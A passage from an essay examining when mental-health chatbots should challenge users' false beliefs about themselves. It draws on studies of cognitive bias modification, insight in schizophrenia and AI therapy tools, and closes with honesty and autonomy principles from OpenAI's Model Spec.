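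A chatbot can sometimes get that information. Rizzo and Whitman are mainly concerned with policies that treat everyone alike, whereas a chatbot talks to one person at a time and can ask whether that person tends to drop out of courses. If Oliver has dropped out of three, the chatbot has a specific reason to help him with this tendency before discussing his chances of passing. If he has finished every course he started, his overconfidence probably isn't what keeps him from dropping out.

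People may also want to know the truth for its own sake. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that getting closer to an ideal is always an improvement if having more of each valuable thing is always better. In the exam example, accurate beliefs are useful only because they lead to better decisions, so becoming more accurate can leave Oliver worse off. If he also values knowing where he stands, he gains something from the correction even when it stops him from studying. He might reasonably think that gain is worth 0.25, but a chatbot would have to ask him to find out.

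## What happens to other beliefs when therapy changes one

The economists' models describe what could happen to Oliver once his excuses are gone. To find out whether it does, researchers need to change one bias in real people and then measure another. Clinical psychologists have done this for years, though usually to make people's thinking more positive rather than to remove a flattering belief.

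### Biases that move together

Suppose a woman with social anxiety gives a talk. She looks mostly at the one man in the audience who is yawning (attention bias), decides that she is boring him (interpretation bias), and later remembers little except the yawn (memory bias). According to the combined cognitive bias hypothesis, biases like these influence one another and together sustain anxiety more than they would separately. If so, helping her interpret the yawn differently should also change what she notices and remembers.

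*The combined cognitive bias hypothesis in anxiety* (Leung, Yiend and colleagues, 2022) pooled 16 studies on whether people with one of these biases tend to have the others. The average correlation was 0.14, or 0.11 without one unusually high result. At 0.11, differences in one bias account for only about 1% of the differences in another.

A meta-analysis of 15 studies tested whether changing one bias changes another. The studies used cognitive bias modification, computer exercises that train people to respond differently. In a common version, people read about ambiguous situations and practise giving them a harmless meaning. The researchers then measured a bias that the exercise had not targeted, such as how readily people's attention went to threatening words. With one outlier excluded, that bias shifted by 0.19 standard deviations relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval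 0.10 to 0.28), which means the average trained person did better on that measure than about 58% of the comparison group.

This is a small spillover. If compensation had been the main effect, the second bias would have got worse.

The change may not have passed from one bias to the other, though. If a more harmless interpretation of the yawn changes what the woman notices, the effect on attention should be larger in studies where the training changed interpretation. Leung and colleagues found no significant difference. They suggest that the exercises acted on both biases directly, because someone who repeatedly practises favouring harmless information may start to favour it everywhere. In that case, a chatbot that questioned a single belief without such practice might have no effect on the others.

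The tests of these biases are also poor. Leung and colleagues mention two studies in which a pair of common tests of attention bias didn't correlate significantly with each other, so the real links between biases could be stronger than 0.11. The training studies are weak evidence about therapy. Of the 19 the researchers reviewed, only one used a clinical sample, and 14 consisted of a single session.

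### Four days of winners or losers

Most bias training is meant to make people's thinking more positive. In *Attention and Interpretation Bias Modification Transfers to Memory Bias*, Zhang, Vrijsen and colleagues (2024) also trained some people to think more negatively, which is closer to taking a favourable bias away. They gave 99 undergraduates, most with few symptoms of depression, four days of either positive or negative training. In each round, the students saw six jumbled words, such as "born loser a I winner was", and made a sentence from five of them. One group had to look at the positive word and use it, which produced "I was born a winner", while the other had to use the negative word.

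Before the training, when they could choose freely, both groups made negative sentences about a quarter of the time. By the fourth day, the negative group made them 88% of the time and the positive group 3%. The researchers then tested the students' memory in several ways.

| What the researchers measured | After positive training | After negative training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of negative words among the training words that students recalled | 36% | 61% |
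| Share of negative words among synonyms that students wrongly thought they had seen | 35% | 49% |
| Pleasantness of a real event from the day before (1 to 9) | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Share of negative words among recalled words that students had applied to themselves | 25% | 27% (not significant) |

Unsurprisingly, students who had spent four days looking at words like "loser" remembered more of them. The result for real events is more interesting, because the training had nothing to do with those events. After each session, students described something emotional that had happened to them the day before. Two researchers who didn't know which training each student had received rated the negative group's events as less pleasant.

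Zhang and colleagues think this reflects a change in how the students processed information, not just in their mood, because any effect on mood had worn off by the next day. But the students described their events straight after training, when the two groups' moods usually still differed. People in a bad mood tend to remember bad things, so mood could explain at least part of the result.

The training had less effect, if any, on how the students saw themselves. The students judged whether each of 24 adjectives described them and later tried to recall the adjectives. The difference between the groups was small. By a rough calculation, it is compatible with a shift of up to about 0.6 standard deviations in the direction of the training or up to about 0.2 in the opposite direction, so a moderate spillover onto self-beliefs is possible, but strong compensation is unlikely. Zhang and colleagues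 suggest that beliefs about oneself form in childhood and are too settled for four days of exercises to change. If so, a chatbot may not easily change them either.

There was no untrained group, so it isn't clear whether the negative training made memories worse, the positive training made them better, or both. But memory changed in the same direction as the training, which favours spillover over compensation.

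Spillover helps when a therapist corrects a harmful bias, because other harmful biases should weaken too, but it can do harm when a chatbot corrects a flattering one. If Oliver learned to take his poor appraisals at face value, he might also remember more of his failures at home and underrate himself as a father. That would be a new harmful bias, as predicted in the original warning. The experiment probably exaggerates this danger, because the students practised a negative bias, whereas an accurate correction would lower Oliver's rating of his work only to 4.

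### Blame for failures and credit for successes

In cognitive restructuring, people think about their own lives rather than unscramble sentences. *Different components of cognitive-behavioral therapy affect specific cognitive mechanisms* (Norbury, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested a short online version. Participants read about how interpretations of events affect feelings, sorted helpful explanations from unhelpful ones, and practised finding other explanations for recent events in their lives.

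Before and after this, they imagined 16 good and 16 bad everyday events happening to them and chose the most likely cause of each from four options. Some options put the cause in the person and others in the outside world. The researchers estimated each person's tendency to choose causes within themselves, separately for good and bad events.

The researchers ran the experiment three times. In the first two, with 100 people each, the comparison group did exercises about emotions that didn't involve reinterpreting anything. In the third, with 208 people, the comparison group learned about setting achievable goals. Restructuring reduced self-blame for bad events every time, by 0.56, 0.34 and 0.28 on the statistical model's scale, and the 90% intervals all excluded zero.

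In the third experiment, restructuring also made people take more credit for good events. This effect (0.46, 90% interval 0.27 to 0.65) was larger than the fall in self-blame in the same experiment. Norbury and colleagues don't report a similar increase in the first two experiments, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

If this finding holds up, it casts doubt on the idea that restructuring simply makes people more accurate. The participants learned to look for outside causes of their failures but took more credit for their successes. They seem to have learned to prefer explanations that were kinder to themselves. If they had learned to give more weight to circumstances in general, they might have taken less credit for their successes, and correcting one bias would have eroded a comforting one. Restructuring may instead strengthen self-serving attribution, one of the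 biases that Rządeczka and colleagues presumably had in mind in their warning.

It is impossible to tell whether the participants ended up with a bias, because imaginary events have no true cause. Someone who used to blame herself for everything may have started judging herself more fairly. The participants had also just learned which explanations count as helpful, so some of them may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Norbury and colleagues acknowledge this. They also tested people only once, immediately afterwards, and did not check whether anyone's symptoms improved.

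Restructuring didn't reliably change whether people saw a cause as affecting their whole life or just one situation. It also didn't affect how much effort they chose to make for a reward in a game. Goal-setting training made people more willing to choose the harder option in that game, but it didn't have restructuring's effects on how they explained events. After restructuring, Oliver might therefore stop blaming himself unfairly for a failed exam but still put off studying for the next one.

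### More confident or more accurate

Leo rates his work at 3 when it deserves a 7. Successful therapy might raise his rating to 5, which would be kinder and more accurate, or all the way to 7. It might also raise it to 9, replacing one bias with another. Researchers can't distinguish these outcomes with questionnaires that measure only whether he feels better about himself, but they have studied two kinds of judgment that they can compare with the facts.

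Fox, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *An observational treatment study of metacognition in anxious-depression*, followed people who were starting an internet CBT programme. Of the 836 who completed the first assessment, 649 had usable data four weeks later. At both assessments, they looked briefly at 210 pairs of sunflowers, decided which flower in each pair had more seeds, and rated their confidence from 1 (guessing) to 6 (certain). The task got harder when people did well and easier when they did badly, which kept everyone right about 70% of the time.

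Average confidence rose from 3.78 to 3.95, while accuracy stayed at 71%. People whose anxiety and depression improved more also gained slightly more confidence (the correlation between change in symptoms and change in confidence was −0.12). This confidence was about something unrelated to the therapy, so its modest rise alongside a modest improvement in mood looks like spillover.

But the therapy may not have caused the rise in confidence. Among 88 people without mental health problems who received no treatment, confidence went from 3.68 to 3.79. Among 82 people taking antidepressants, it went from 3.77 to 4.07. The rise was statistically significant only in the two treated groups, but testing whether treatment caused it requires comparing the groups, and the three groups' rises did not differ significantly. People may simply become more confident the second time they do a task.

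The patients in Fox and colleagues' study started out no less confident, on average, than the healthy group, so the results give limited support to the suggestion that treatment may bring people's confidence back to normal. More anxious and depressed patients were only slightly less confident than other patients. A rating of "4 out of 6" isn't a probability, so we can't tell whether it is the right level of confidence for someone who is right 71% of the time. The patients came to rate their own judgment more favourably, but we don't know whether this made them better or worse calibrated.

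Predictions of everyday events are easier to check. In *Improving Positive Life Event Predictions through Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Ezawa, Goldstein and Strunk (2020) asked 67 patients with depression, before and after a course of CBT, to estimate the chances of 40 events happening in the following week, and later asked which had happened. They were mainly interested in how informative the predictions were, meaning how well they distinguished events that happened from events that didn't, rather than in how optimistic or pessimistic the patients were overall.

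Suppose a patient estimates the chances of ten pleasant events, four of which happen. Before therapy, she gave every event a 30% chance. After therapy, she gives 45% to the four that happen and 20% to the six that don't. Her average prediction is still 30%, so she is as pessimistic as before, but she has become better at telling which of the events will happen.

This is roughly what Ezawa and colleagues found. Predictions of pleasant events became more informative, while predictions of unpleasant events did not. Overall optimism or pessimism hardly changed (0.12 standard deviations, not significant). This comparison included only 43 patients, so it could have missed a moderate change, and the study had no untreated group. Still, it shows no sign that CBT turned pessimists into optimists.

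However, the improvement in predictions was not associated with an improvement in symptoms. Patients could evidently feel better without predicting more accurately. This counts against the idea that therapy works mainly by making people accurate, though it doesn't show that an inaccurate view would have helped them more.

Whether therapy makes people more realistic or more self-flattering seems to depend on the judgment. Patients may learn from the facts when they can check them, such as whether a friend phones this week, but settle on the kinder explanation when they can't, as with the cause of a quarrel. The researchers didn't find that people became harder on themselves in either case. However, nearly all the patients in the treatment studies had sought help, and someone like Oliver, who needs an unwelcome correction, might react differently.

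### The insight paradox

Treatment for psychosis is a closer comparison because it often takes away a comforting false belief. Many people with schizophrenia don't think they are ill. Psychiatrists say patients have insight when they know they have a mental illness, can recognise strange experiences as symptoms, and accept that they need treatment. *Clinical and cognitive insight in schizophrenia* (2026), a narrative review, reports that about 50–80% of patients lack insight to some degree.

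If believing "I am not ill" protects people, those who recognise that they are ill should feel worse, and on average they do, slightly. *Is good insight associated with depression among patients with schizophrenia?* (Belvederi Murri, Respino and colleagues, 2015) pooled 59 studies and found a correlation of 0.14 between insight and depression. Patients who recognised that they had a mental disorder were somewhat more depressed, as were those who attributed their symptoms to it, but those who accepted that they needed treatment were not. Accepting that one needs treatment is apparently less painful than thinking of oneself as mentally ill.

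In another meta-analysis, *The insight paradox in schizophrenia*, Davis, Lysaker and colleagues (2020) found that patients with better insight had a lower quality of life. The link was weaker among people with more severe symptoms. Awareness of being ill was the only aspect of insight significantly linked to quality of life.

Part of this link could come from how researchers measure quality of life. *Is too much insight bad for you?* (Lopez-Morinigo and David, 2024) describes a large American trial in which patients with poor insight rated their quality of life higher than their doctors rated it. A man who doesn't realise he is ill may also not notice that he has lost touch with his friends. If he later notices both, his rating of his life will fall even though his life hasn't changed.

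Researchers call this a paradox because insight also helps patients, or at least accompanies better outcomes. Lopez-Morinigo and David report that patients with more insight have less severe psychotic symptoms, function better and receive less coercive treatment. *The role of insight, social rank, mindfulness and self‐compassion in depression* (2023) adds that these patients are more likely to keep taking their medication and less likely to relapse. Denial could therefore make patients feel better without protecting them, because it keeps them away from treatment.

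### What a patient believes about the illness

Suppose a man with schizophrenia falsely believes that he isn't ill and that people with schizophrenia can never hold down a job. The second belief doesn't discourage him, because he doesn't think it applies to him. Then treatment gives him insight into his illness. He thinks no worse of people with schizophrenia than he did before, but he now counts himself among them and stops looking for work, which would be a clear case of unmasking.

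Psychiatrists use the term internalised stigma for people's application of society's prejudices about mental illness to themselves. If unmasking explains the insight paradox, insight should mainly harm people who accept these prejudices. In 2007, Lysaker, Roe and Yanos grouped 75 outpatients by insight and internalised stigma. As *Social Functioning Interventions in Psychosis* reports, patients with high insight and minimal stigma functioned better socially than the other groups, including those with high insight who had accepted the prejudices. *The Psychosocial Impact of Insight Paradox and Internalized Stigma* (2025) describes a similar pattern in people with chronic psychosis, many of whom had spent long periods in institutions. Those with high insight and low stigma had higher self-esteem, more hope and a better quality of life.

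These studies measured everything at one time, so cause and effect could be reversed. A patient who has a job and friends has good reason to reject the idea that people with schizophrenia can't cope. But we would expect this pattern from unmasking, and it is hard to explain if losing the belief "I am not ill" is harmful in itself.

If one belief worsened to compensate for an improvement in another, internalised stigma would grow as insight improved. The evidence conflicts. *Internalized Stigma, Insight, Social Anxiety and Quality of Life in First-Episode Psychosis* (2026) found that patients with more insight were more likely to have high levels of internalised stigma. In *The association between insight and depressive symptoms in schizophrenia*, Amore, Belvederi Murri and colleagues (2020) found little or no connection between insight and internalised stigma in 921 patients with stable symptoms,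 after allowing for other factors.

Even a clear connection would be hard to interpret. Questionnaires about internalised stigma measure how far people agree that the prejudices apply to them, and someone who doesn't think he is ill has little reason to agree. His score could therefore rise when he accepts the diagnosis, even if his opinion of people with schizophrenia hasn't changed. To distinguish unmasking from compensation, researchers would have to ask him what he thinks of people with schizophrenia in general, before and after he gains insight.

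There may be no second bias. Lopez-Morinigo and David quote earlier researchers' conclusion that "psychosis is indeed what patients are depressed about". People can lose their jobs and relationships because of schizophrenia, and it isn't irrational to be sad about that. A patient who became depressed for this reason would have suffered from losing a false belief, but no other bias would have emerged. His case would fit the first premise of the original argument but not the third.

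### Whether insight comes first

All this assumes that insight leads to depression, but depression could also lead to insight. Depressed people tend to think the worst about themselves, and "I have a serious mental illness" is a pessimistic thought that happens to be true. This resembles depressive realism, although here they may be right only because they are pessimistic. In one study that Lopez-Morinigo and David describe, researchers measured insight and depression at least four times and found that the two rose and fell together, so neither clearly came first.

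Amore and colleagues tried to work out the direction statistically. They used an algorithm that draws the arrows between symptoms that best fit the data, and ran it on 1,000 resamples of the data. When there was an arrow between insight and self-depreciation (a low opinion of oneself), it ran from insight to self-depreciation 96% of the time.

The 96% means that the algorithm nearly always made the same choice, given its assumptions, not that there is a 96% chance that insight lowers patients' opinion of themselves. One of those assumptions is that causes never run in a circle, so it couldn't have detected insight and depression each affecting the other. The researchers also advise caution because they measured each patient only once. Still, self-depreciation was the depressive symptom most closely tied to insight. If illness awareness harms people mainly by lowering their opinion of themselves,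 the comparison with Oliver is closer than it first appears.

Studies that follow patients over time are more informative, and a recent one is fairly reassuring. *Changes in insight and outcome over the early course of first-episode psychosis* (Lopez-Morinigo, Diaz-Caneja and colleagues, 2026) analysed 443 people who took the antipsychotic amisulpride for four weeks in a European trial. Clinicians rated their insight at the start and at the end, when 371 remained.

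| | Correlation with better insight at the start | Correlation with better insight after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.16 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Suicidality | 0.10 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Self-rated wellbeing | −0.11 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Severity of illness | −0.34 | −0.44 |
| Social functioning | 0.21 | 0.37 |

At the start, patients with more insight were slightly more depressed, as the insight paradox predicts, but four weeks later they were not. About 54% of patients had gained insight by then. Those who gained more were no more depressed or suicidal at the end than those who gained less, and were more likely to have recovered from their psychotic symptoms.

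In a result that looks less reassuring, patients who started with more insight were more depressed at four weeks, after the researchers adjusted for severity of illness. But these patients had also been more depressed at the start, and the researchers don't list earlier depression among the factors they adjusted for, so the later difference may just be left over from the earlier one.

The trial tested a drug, amisulpride, rather than a way of improving insight. The drug also reduced hallucinations and delusions, and that relief could have hidden any loss of morale patients felt on learning that they were ill. Oliver would be in a similar position if he accepted his poor appraisals while his work was improving, but a chatbot that only corrected his opinion of his work would give him the bad news without the improvement.

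Four weeks is also short. Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues cite a French study that followed patients for 12 months and found that insight did lead to more depression and suicidality and a worse quality of life. Amore and colleagues report that in most studies that followed patients over time, gains in insight came before depressive symptoms. However, Lopez-Morinigo and David describe three groups of patients, 690 people in all, followed for 3 to 10 years after a first episode of psychosis. Insight was not directly linked to suicide risk in any group. Previous suicide attempts and depression seemed to account for the apparent connection.

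The best test would be to improve insight deliberately in some patients and not in others. Trials of metacognitive training, which teaches people with psychosis to notice and question their own habits of thought, come closest to this. A meta-analysis that Lopez-Morinigo and David cite found that the training improved insight and found no negative effects on mood, but no trial followed patients for more than six months. This is the strongest evidence so far that people can lose a false belief about themselves without becoming depressed, at least when someone helps them do it gradually. It doesn't rule out harm to a minority, such as patients who accept both the diagnosis and all the prejudices about it.

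None of the research on anxiety, depression or psychosis provides clear evidence of compensation, but most of the studies would not have detected it. Researchers expected biases to change together, so they measured closely related ones. A test of memory for negative words, for example, would not detect a new habit of blaming other people. Amore and colleagues, however, measured hostility. If patients who admit that they are ill generally consoled themselves by blaming other people, those with better insight should have been more hostile, but they were less so.

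## Correcting harmful beliefs while leaving useful ones in place

Researchers may need years to find out how often losing one bias makes another worse, but developers have to decide before then what their chatbots will challenge. A chatbot could check a few things about each belief before challenging it, since a list of good and bad biases won't help developers much.

### Five questions about a belief

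A designer could build the check around five questions.

1. Is the belief false, as far as the chatbot can tell?
2. Does it cost the user or anyone else anything?
3. What does it support, such as the user's mood, effort or trust in other people?
4. What would the user believe instead?
5. Can the user cope with the change now?

If the belief could well be true, the chatbot should find out more before arguing with it. It can leave a false belief alone if the belief harms nobody. If the belief is harmful but also supports something the user needs, the chatbot should usually help her find another way to support it before challenging the belief, unless waiting would do more damage than losing the belief suddenly. A user in crisis needs help from a person before anyone examines her beliefs.

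| | "I ruin everything" | "I am better at my job than most" | "My roulette system works" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False?** | Yes, she delivered four reports on time | The chatbot can't tell unless she mentions her appraisals | Yes, whatever the user's results so far |
| **Costly?** | It distresses her and may stop her applying for a promotion | Not today | It costs him money, and often his family too |
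| **Supports what?** | Perhaps some extra care over her work | Her confidence on bad days | His hope of winning back what he has lost |
| **What instead?** | "I missed a deadline that mattered, and I usually meet them" | Something true that she is proud of | A realistic plan for his debts |
| **Can the user cope now?** | Probably | Less easily just after missing a deadline | Perhaps only with help, if he sees no other way out of debt |
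| **What the chatbot does** | Examines it with her | Leaves it alone until something depends on it | Challenges it soon and helps him find support |

"I ruin everything" is the easiest of the three, though even this belief could be useful. If the office manager says she checks her reports because she fears ruining things, the chatbot could help her write a checklist before it tries to correct the belief.

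The chatbot has no reason to bring up her boast on the day she misses a deadline. If she later asks whether to apply for the promotion, it should ask about her appraisals, because she now needs an accurate view of her chances.

The gambler's belief is false, but his experience seems to confirm it. Suppose he bets £10 on red, doubles his stake after each loss, and stops when he wins or has lost six times in a row. On a European wheel, he finishes £10 ahead in about 98% of attempts. In the rest he loses 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 + 320, or £630. His average result is 0.9817 × £10 − 0.0183 × £630, a loss of about £1.70 per attempt.

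The chatbot can work this out without knowing anything about him. But if he says the system is his only way out of debt, learning that it doesn't work could leave him without hope. The chatbot should still tell him, but it should also ask whether he has thought of harming himself and direct him to someone who can help.

A chatbot will rarely be certain of its answers, so the designer also has to decide how sure it needs to be. Let *p* be the probability that a belief does more harm than good. Let *H* be the benefit of correcting it if it does, and *L* the loss from correcting it if it was protecting the user. Correction is worthwhile on average if

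*pH* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means *p* > *L*/(*H* + *L*).

If *H* is ten times *L*, as it might be for the gambler, the chatbot should challenge the belief even if *p* is only 0.1. If *L* is three times *H*, as it might be for the boast, the chatbot should challenge the belief only if *p* is above 0.75. Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but the formula shows why a chatbot that is unsure should leave a mildly flattering belief alone and still challenge one that is making someone lose their savings.

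### Socratic questioning

Once the chatbot has selected a belief to examine, it can use Socratic questioning instead of arguing. In this method, a therapist asks questions that lead people to test their own beliefs. *The Art of Socratic Inquiry* (2026) describes a version with four stages: stating the claim, weighing the evidence, considering counterarguments and exploring alternatives.

The chatbot might first ask the gambler what he expects the system to do. It could then ask how often he has won £10, how much six losses in a row would cost him, and how many £10 wins he would need to recover that money. He would need 63. Six losses in a row happen about once in every 55 attempts, so he can see for himself that his wins won't cover his losses.

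This method protects true beliefs. If a chatbot questions Nadia about her work, she will mention her excellent appraisals and keep her good opinion of it. But Oliver would lose his good opinion of his work if he were asked the same questions, however much he needed it. The chatbot therefore has to decide beforehand whether to question a belief. *The Art of Socratic Inquiry* states that existing methods give developers little control over timing, and it proposes a framework for planning when to ask as well as what to ask.

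Chatbots can also ask Socratic questions badly. Mental health professionals reviewed 95 conversations for Wang and colleagues. They praised many of the chatbot's questions but objected to those that ended in "right?", because anxious people tend to agree even when they are not convinced. The chatbot also took "maybe" for a yes, when it is often closer to a no, and continued the exercise when a user's replies became short and uninterested. One professional said that when a client answers "sure, maybe", she pauses to explore the uncertainty. A user who depends on a belief may not say so, and hesitation could be the only sign of that dependence the chatbot gets.

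Some models seldom question users' beliefs. For *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), experts classified replies from several models that anyone can download. Mistral, DeepSeek-R1-8B and Gemma3 mainly validated the user's feelings in 55% to 67% of their replies, asked Socratic questions in 7% to 36%, and offered restructuring in 6% to 24%. Models like these would probably leave many protective beliefs in place, along with harmful ones such as "I ruin everything."

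### Finding a true belief first

Oliver may not need a false view of himself if a favourable one is what helps him, as the studies by Humberg and colleagues suggest. Before discussing his appraisals, a chatbot could ask what colleagues come to him for. He might remember that he trains new staff well and that two of them have thanked him. When he next complains about his manager, he could admit that his own work is weak without concluding that he is no use to anyone.

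This order resembles the exam example, in which Oliver could safely learn his true chance of passing once he had a way to make himself study. No one has tested this order directly. A test would need to compare people who found a true source of pride before a correction with people who received the correction straight away.

The replacement has to be believable, which is harder when the chatbot writes it. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person, following the steps of restructuring without showing them to the participant. Participants answered questions on 1-to-5 scales before and after reading the new version.

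| What participants rated | Average change |
|---|---|
| Negative feelings | −0.61 |
| Positive feelings | +0.05 |
| How well the text reflected the person they wanted to be | +0.61 |
| How well it reflected the person they were now | −1.29 |
| How far the text felt like their own | −1.93 |

The fall in negative feelings may not be entirely due to the rewriting. Participants gave the earlier ratings just after writing about something stressful, so they might have felt better a few minutes later anyway, and the study had no comparison group.

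The kinder version made some people feel worse. One man could not visit his family because of his visa, and the model wrote that he could find ways to stay connected. He called this "empty talk" and said the text made him feel inadequate because he couldn't take the steps it suggested. Another participant said the positive tone made "my dark side seem even darker". They may have felt as Leo would if a chatbot told him his work was perfect. He would know it wasn't true, and might feel further than ever from the person it described.

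When participants could edit the text, they often made it more modest. One did not feel confident enough to say she would "commit" to embracing her identity. Another said she would be more open to several suggestions than to a single instruction. A chatbot could therefore offer two or three replacements for the user to reword or, better, ask the user to write one.

Replacements that people come up with themselves may also be inaccurate. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested overit, a chatbot that helps people rethink the end of a relationship. They randomly assigned 254 adults to either one chatbot conversation of about 20 minutes or questionnaires alone. Among those who completed the questionnaires a week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in the questionnaire-only group, a difference of 0.70 standard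 deviations. After about five weeks, the difference was 0.26 standard deviations.

The instructions for overit include the line "You MUST identify at least one core limiting belief before moving forward." The chatbot then explores the evidence for and against the belief and asks "what if" questions. That makes sense for people who think they will never find love again, but a user without a harmful false belief would still have to give the chatbot something to challenge.

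Participants reported opposite kinds of insight. One stopped taking the blame and concluded, "I was failed by someone I trusted." Another realised, "I was self-sabotaging." Both could be right. But Menzel and colleagues measured distress rather than accuracy or self-esteem, and neither they nor the chatbot had the former partner's account, so the first participant may have lost an unfair habit of self-blame or gained a self-serving explanation.

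### Leaving the thought alone

Cognitive defusion is a way to help someone with a painful thought without deciding whether it is true. It comes from acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), a form of CBT that teaches people to act on what matters to them even while difficult thoughts remain. The office manager might practise saying, "I'm having the thought that I ruin everything," instead of weighing the evidence for it. The thought's content stays the same, but she learns to treat it as something passing through her mind rather than a fact she must act on.

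Defusion might help Petra, who is right that she is bad at her job, by stopping the thought from spoiling her evenings. It also leaves flattering beliefs alone, as long as the chatbot uses it only on painful thoughts. If the office manager learned to distance herself from all her thoughts, her good opinion of her work might comfort her less too.

Defusion would not be enough for the gambler. It might get him through an urge to bet, but he would still believe in his system the next morning.

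Lavelle, Dunne and colleagues (2021), in *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Defusion versus Cognitive Restructuring for Negative Self-Referential Thoughts*, randomly assigned 223 people to a defusion chatbot, a restructuring chatbot or a control group for five days. They expected defusion to make people's negative thoughts about themselves less believable than restructuring would, but found no significant differences in how believable, negative or uncomfortable the thoughts were, or in how willing people were to have them.

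But 72% of the participants dropped out, and judging by the reported statistics, the comparisons included only about 28 people. The pilot therefore provides very little evidence about which technique is better. Lavelle and colleagues thought the chatbots' poor usability contributed to both the dropout and the weak results, and those chatbots are now several generations old.

A newer system suggests that language models can at least recognise when defusion might help. In *Mind Companion*, Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026) built an ACT-based agent with a voice and an animated face. A language model analyses each user statement. For example, it identifies "I am a failure" as a sign that the user is treating a thought as literal reality, which ACT therapists call fusion.

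Eleven psychotherapists rated the agent's replies above those human therapists had given in real sessions, at least when the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But they judged individual replies, so the result doesn't show that users' thoughts had any less influence on them.

### What the chatbot can't see

Developers could add the five questions to a chatbot without much new technology. In *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2025), a language model chose a therapeutic strategy, such as asking a question or reflecting back the user's words, before it wrote a reply. In a ten-day study with 21 people, this worked about as well as a chatbot that followed a full expert script, and it needed less than 40% of the scripted material. The chatbots encouraged healthier habits rather than challenging beliefs, but a developer could use the same strategy step to decide whether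 to challenge a belief.

Menzel and colleagues also used one call to the model to write overit's reply and another to check whether the conversation had reached goals such as identifying and challenging a belief. They explain that a model instructed to both comfort and challenge people tends to only comfort them. Developers could use a similar check to identify what a belief supports before the chatbot challenges it.

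The information for that check is harder to get. In *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions*, Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) created a set of support conversations labelled with the type, intensity and risk level of each distortion. A model trained on these labels might learn to treat a dangerous distortion more urgently than a mild one. It would also need labels for what a belief does for the person, and an outsider reading the conversation often couldn't supply them.

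Users also leave things out, though a chatbot's memory can help a little. Mind Companion stores up to 100 facts about a user, including her relationships and medical history, so a similar system could record that a cancer patient takes her medication. That record won't help if she stops and doesn't mention it.

The user herself may not know how a belief helps her. Suppose the patient's husband cooks the special meals and feels this is the one thing he can do for her. If a chatbot persuades her that the diet has no effect, they may both lose the comfort the meals gave them, which neither would have mentioned.

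The chatbot should therefore proceed in small steps and ask in the next conversation how the user has been since the last one. If the user feels worse, it can stop challenging them and help them find other support. But it can't easily undo the correction. Once Oliver has accepted that his appraisals are fair, for example, he can't simply decide to disbelieve them again.

Some users need more than caution. When someone is suicidal, the safety check in Mind Companion ends the conversation, shows emergency contacts and keeps the person from resuming until a clinician has reviewed the case. It warns people with signs of delusions or mania that talking to the AI may not help them but lets them continue, which seems too permissive if the chatbot's agreement can strengthen delusions.

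### Silence, agreement and direct questions

A chatbot that leaves some false beliefs alone has to do so without lying. Suppose Oliver tells the chatbot about his appraisals and then says, "I'm one of the best people here." The chatbot can leave this belief unchallenged by asking what went well this week, but answering "You clearly are" would affirm something it has good reason to think false. If he asks, "Am I good at my job?", changing the subject would be evasive.

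An honest answer does not have to be harsh. The chatbot could say that his appraisals suggest his work is much weaker than he believes, that it is relying only on his account, and that he seems to be good at training new staff. It could then ask whether he wants to look at the appraisals together.

A chatbot's silence about a belief is honest only if users don't mistake it for agreement. Cheng and colleagues found that people often take neutral replies as agreement, and users of a chatbot that promises to correct biased thinking might reasonably assume that whatever it doesn't challenge is true. Developers could avoid this by explaining at the start that the chatbot won't comment on every belief. They could also ask users whether they want to be told when they seem to be judging themselves too generously.

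The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti argues for tolerating some irrational beliefs. In a 2020 book, she calls a belief "epistemically innocent" if it gives someone a significant benefit as a knower that they could not get from a less irrational belief at the time. The benefit she has in mind is something like staying engaged with other people and able to learn from them.

One of Bortolotti's examples is a musician who lost the use of his arms and legs in a car accident. His partner had left him, but he was convinced they were still together. The delusion faded as he recovered. She argues that such a belief may keep a person from being overwhelmed when he could not bear the truth. She makes a similar argument about everyday optimism, which can keep people pursuing goals they would otherwise abandon.

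Her second condition matters most for a chatbot. Oliver's belief is not innocent in her sense if his talent for training people could support him just as well. Even if the belief isn't replaceable now, it may become so later, so a chatbot that has left it alone has reason to revisit it. Bortolotti's argument is about the person who holds the belief, so it can show that Oliver isn't at fault for overrating himself without showing that anyone else may encourage him to do so.

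One objection to leaving false beliefs in place is that people can't run their own lives if they are wrong about their choices. If Oliver turns down training because he wrongly thinks he doesn't need it, his choice is only partly his own. A chatbot that withheld the truth because it judged him too fragile would also be managing him rather than helping him. But people need some confidence to act on their own decisions, and a chatbot that corrects them uninvited isn't respecting their wishes either. Asking Oliver what he wants to know answers most of this objection, except where his mistake harms other people.

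A separate objection to flattering falsehoods is that even if one did Oliver good, he could no longer rely on the chatbot's praise once he found out. This is a strong reason for a chatbot never to affirm what it thinks is false, but a much weaker reason for it to volunteer every unwelcome truth.

The companies that make the underlying models have taken positions on some of this. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

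These values can conflict when someone holds a comforting false belief. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model undermines people's agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI wants the model to raise relevant information and help people reflect, without treating its guess about their eventual decision as a decision they have made. By this standard, a chatbot could ask the office manager whether she wants to check her appraisals before applying for the promotion, but it shouldn't decide for her that she would rather not know.

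OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already told models to help users rather than flatter them or always agree with them. Mowshowitz considers the new version of the spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

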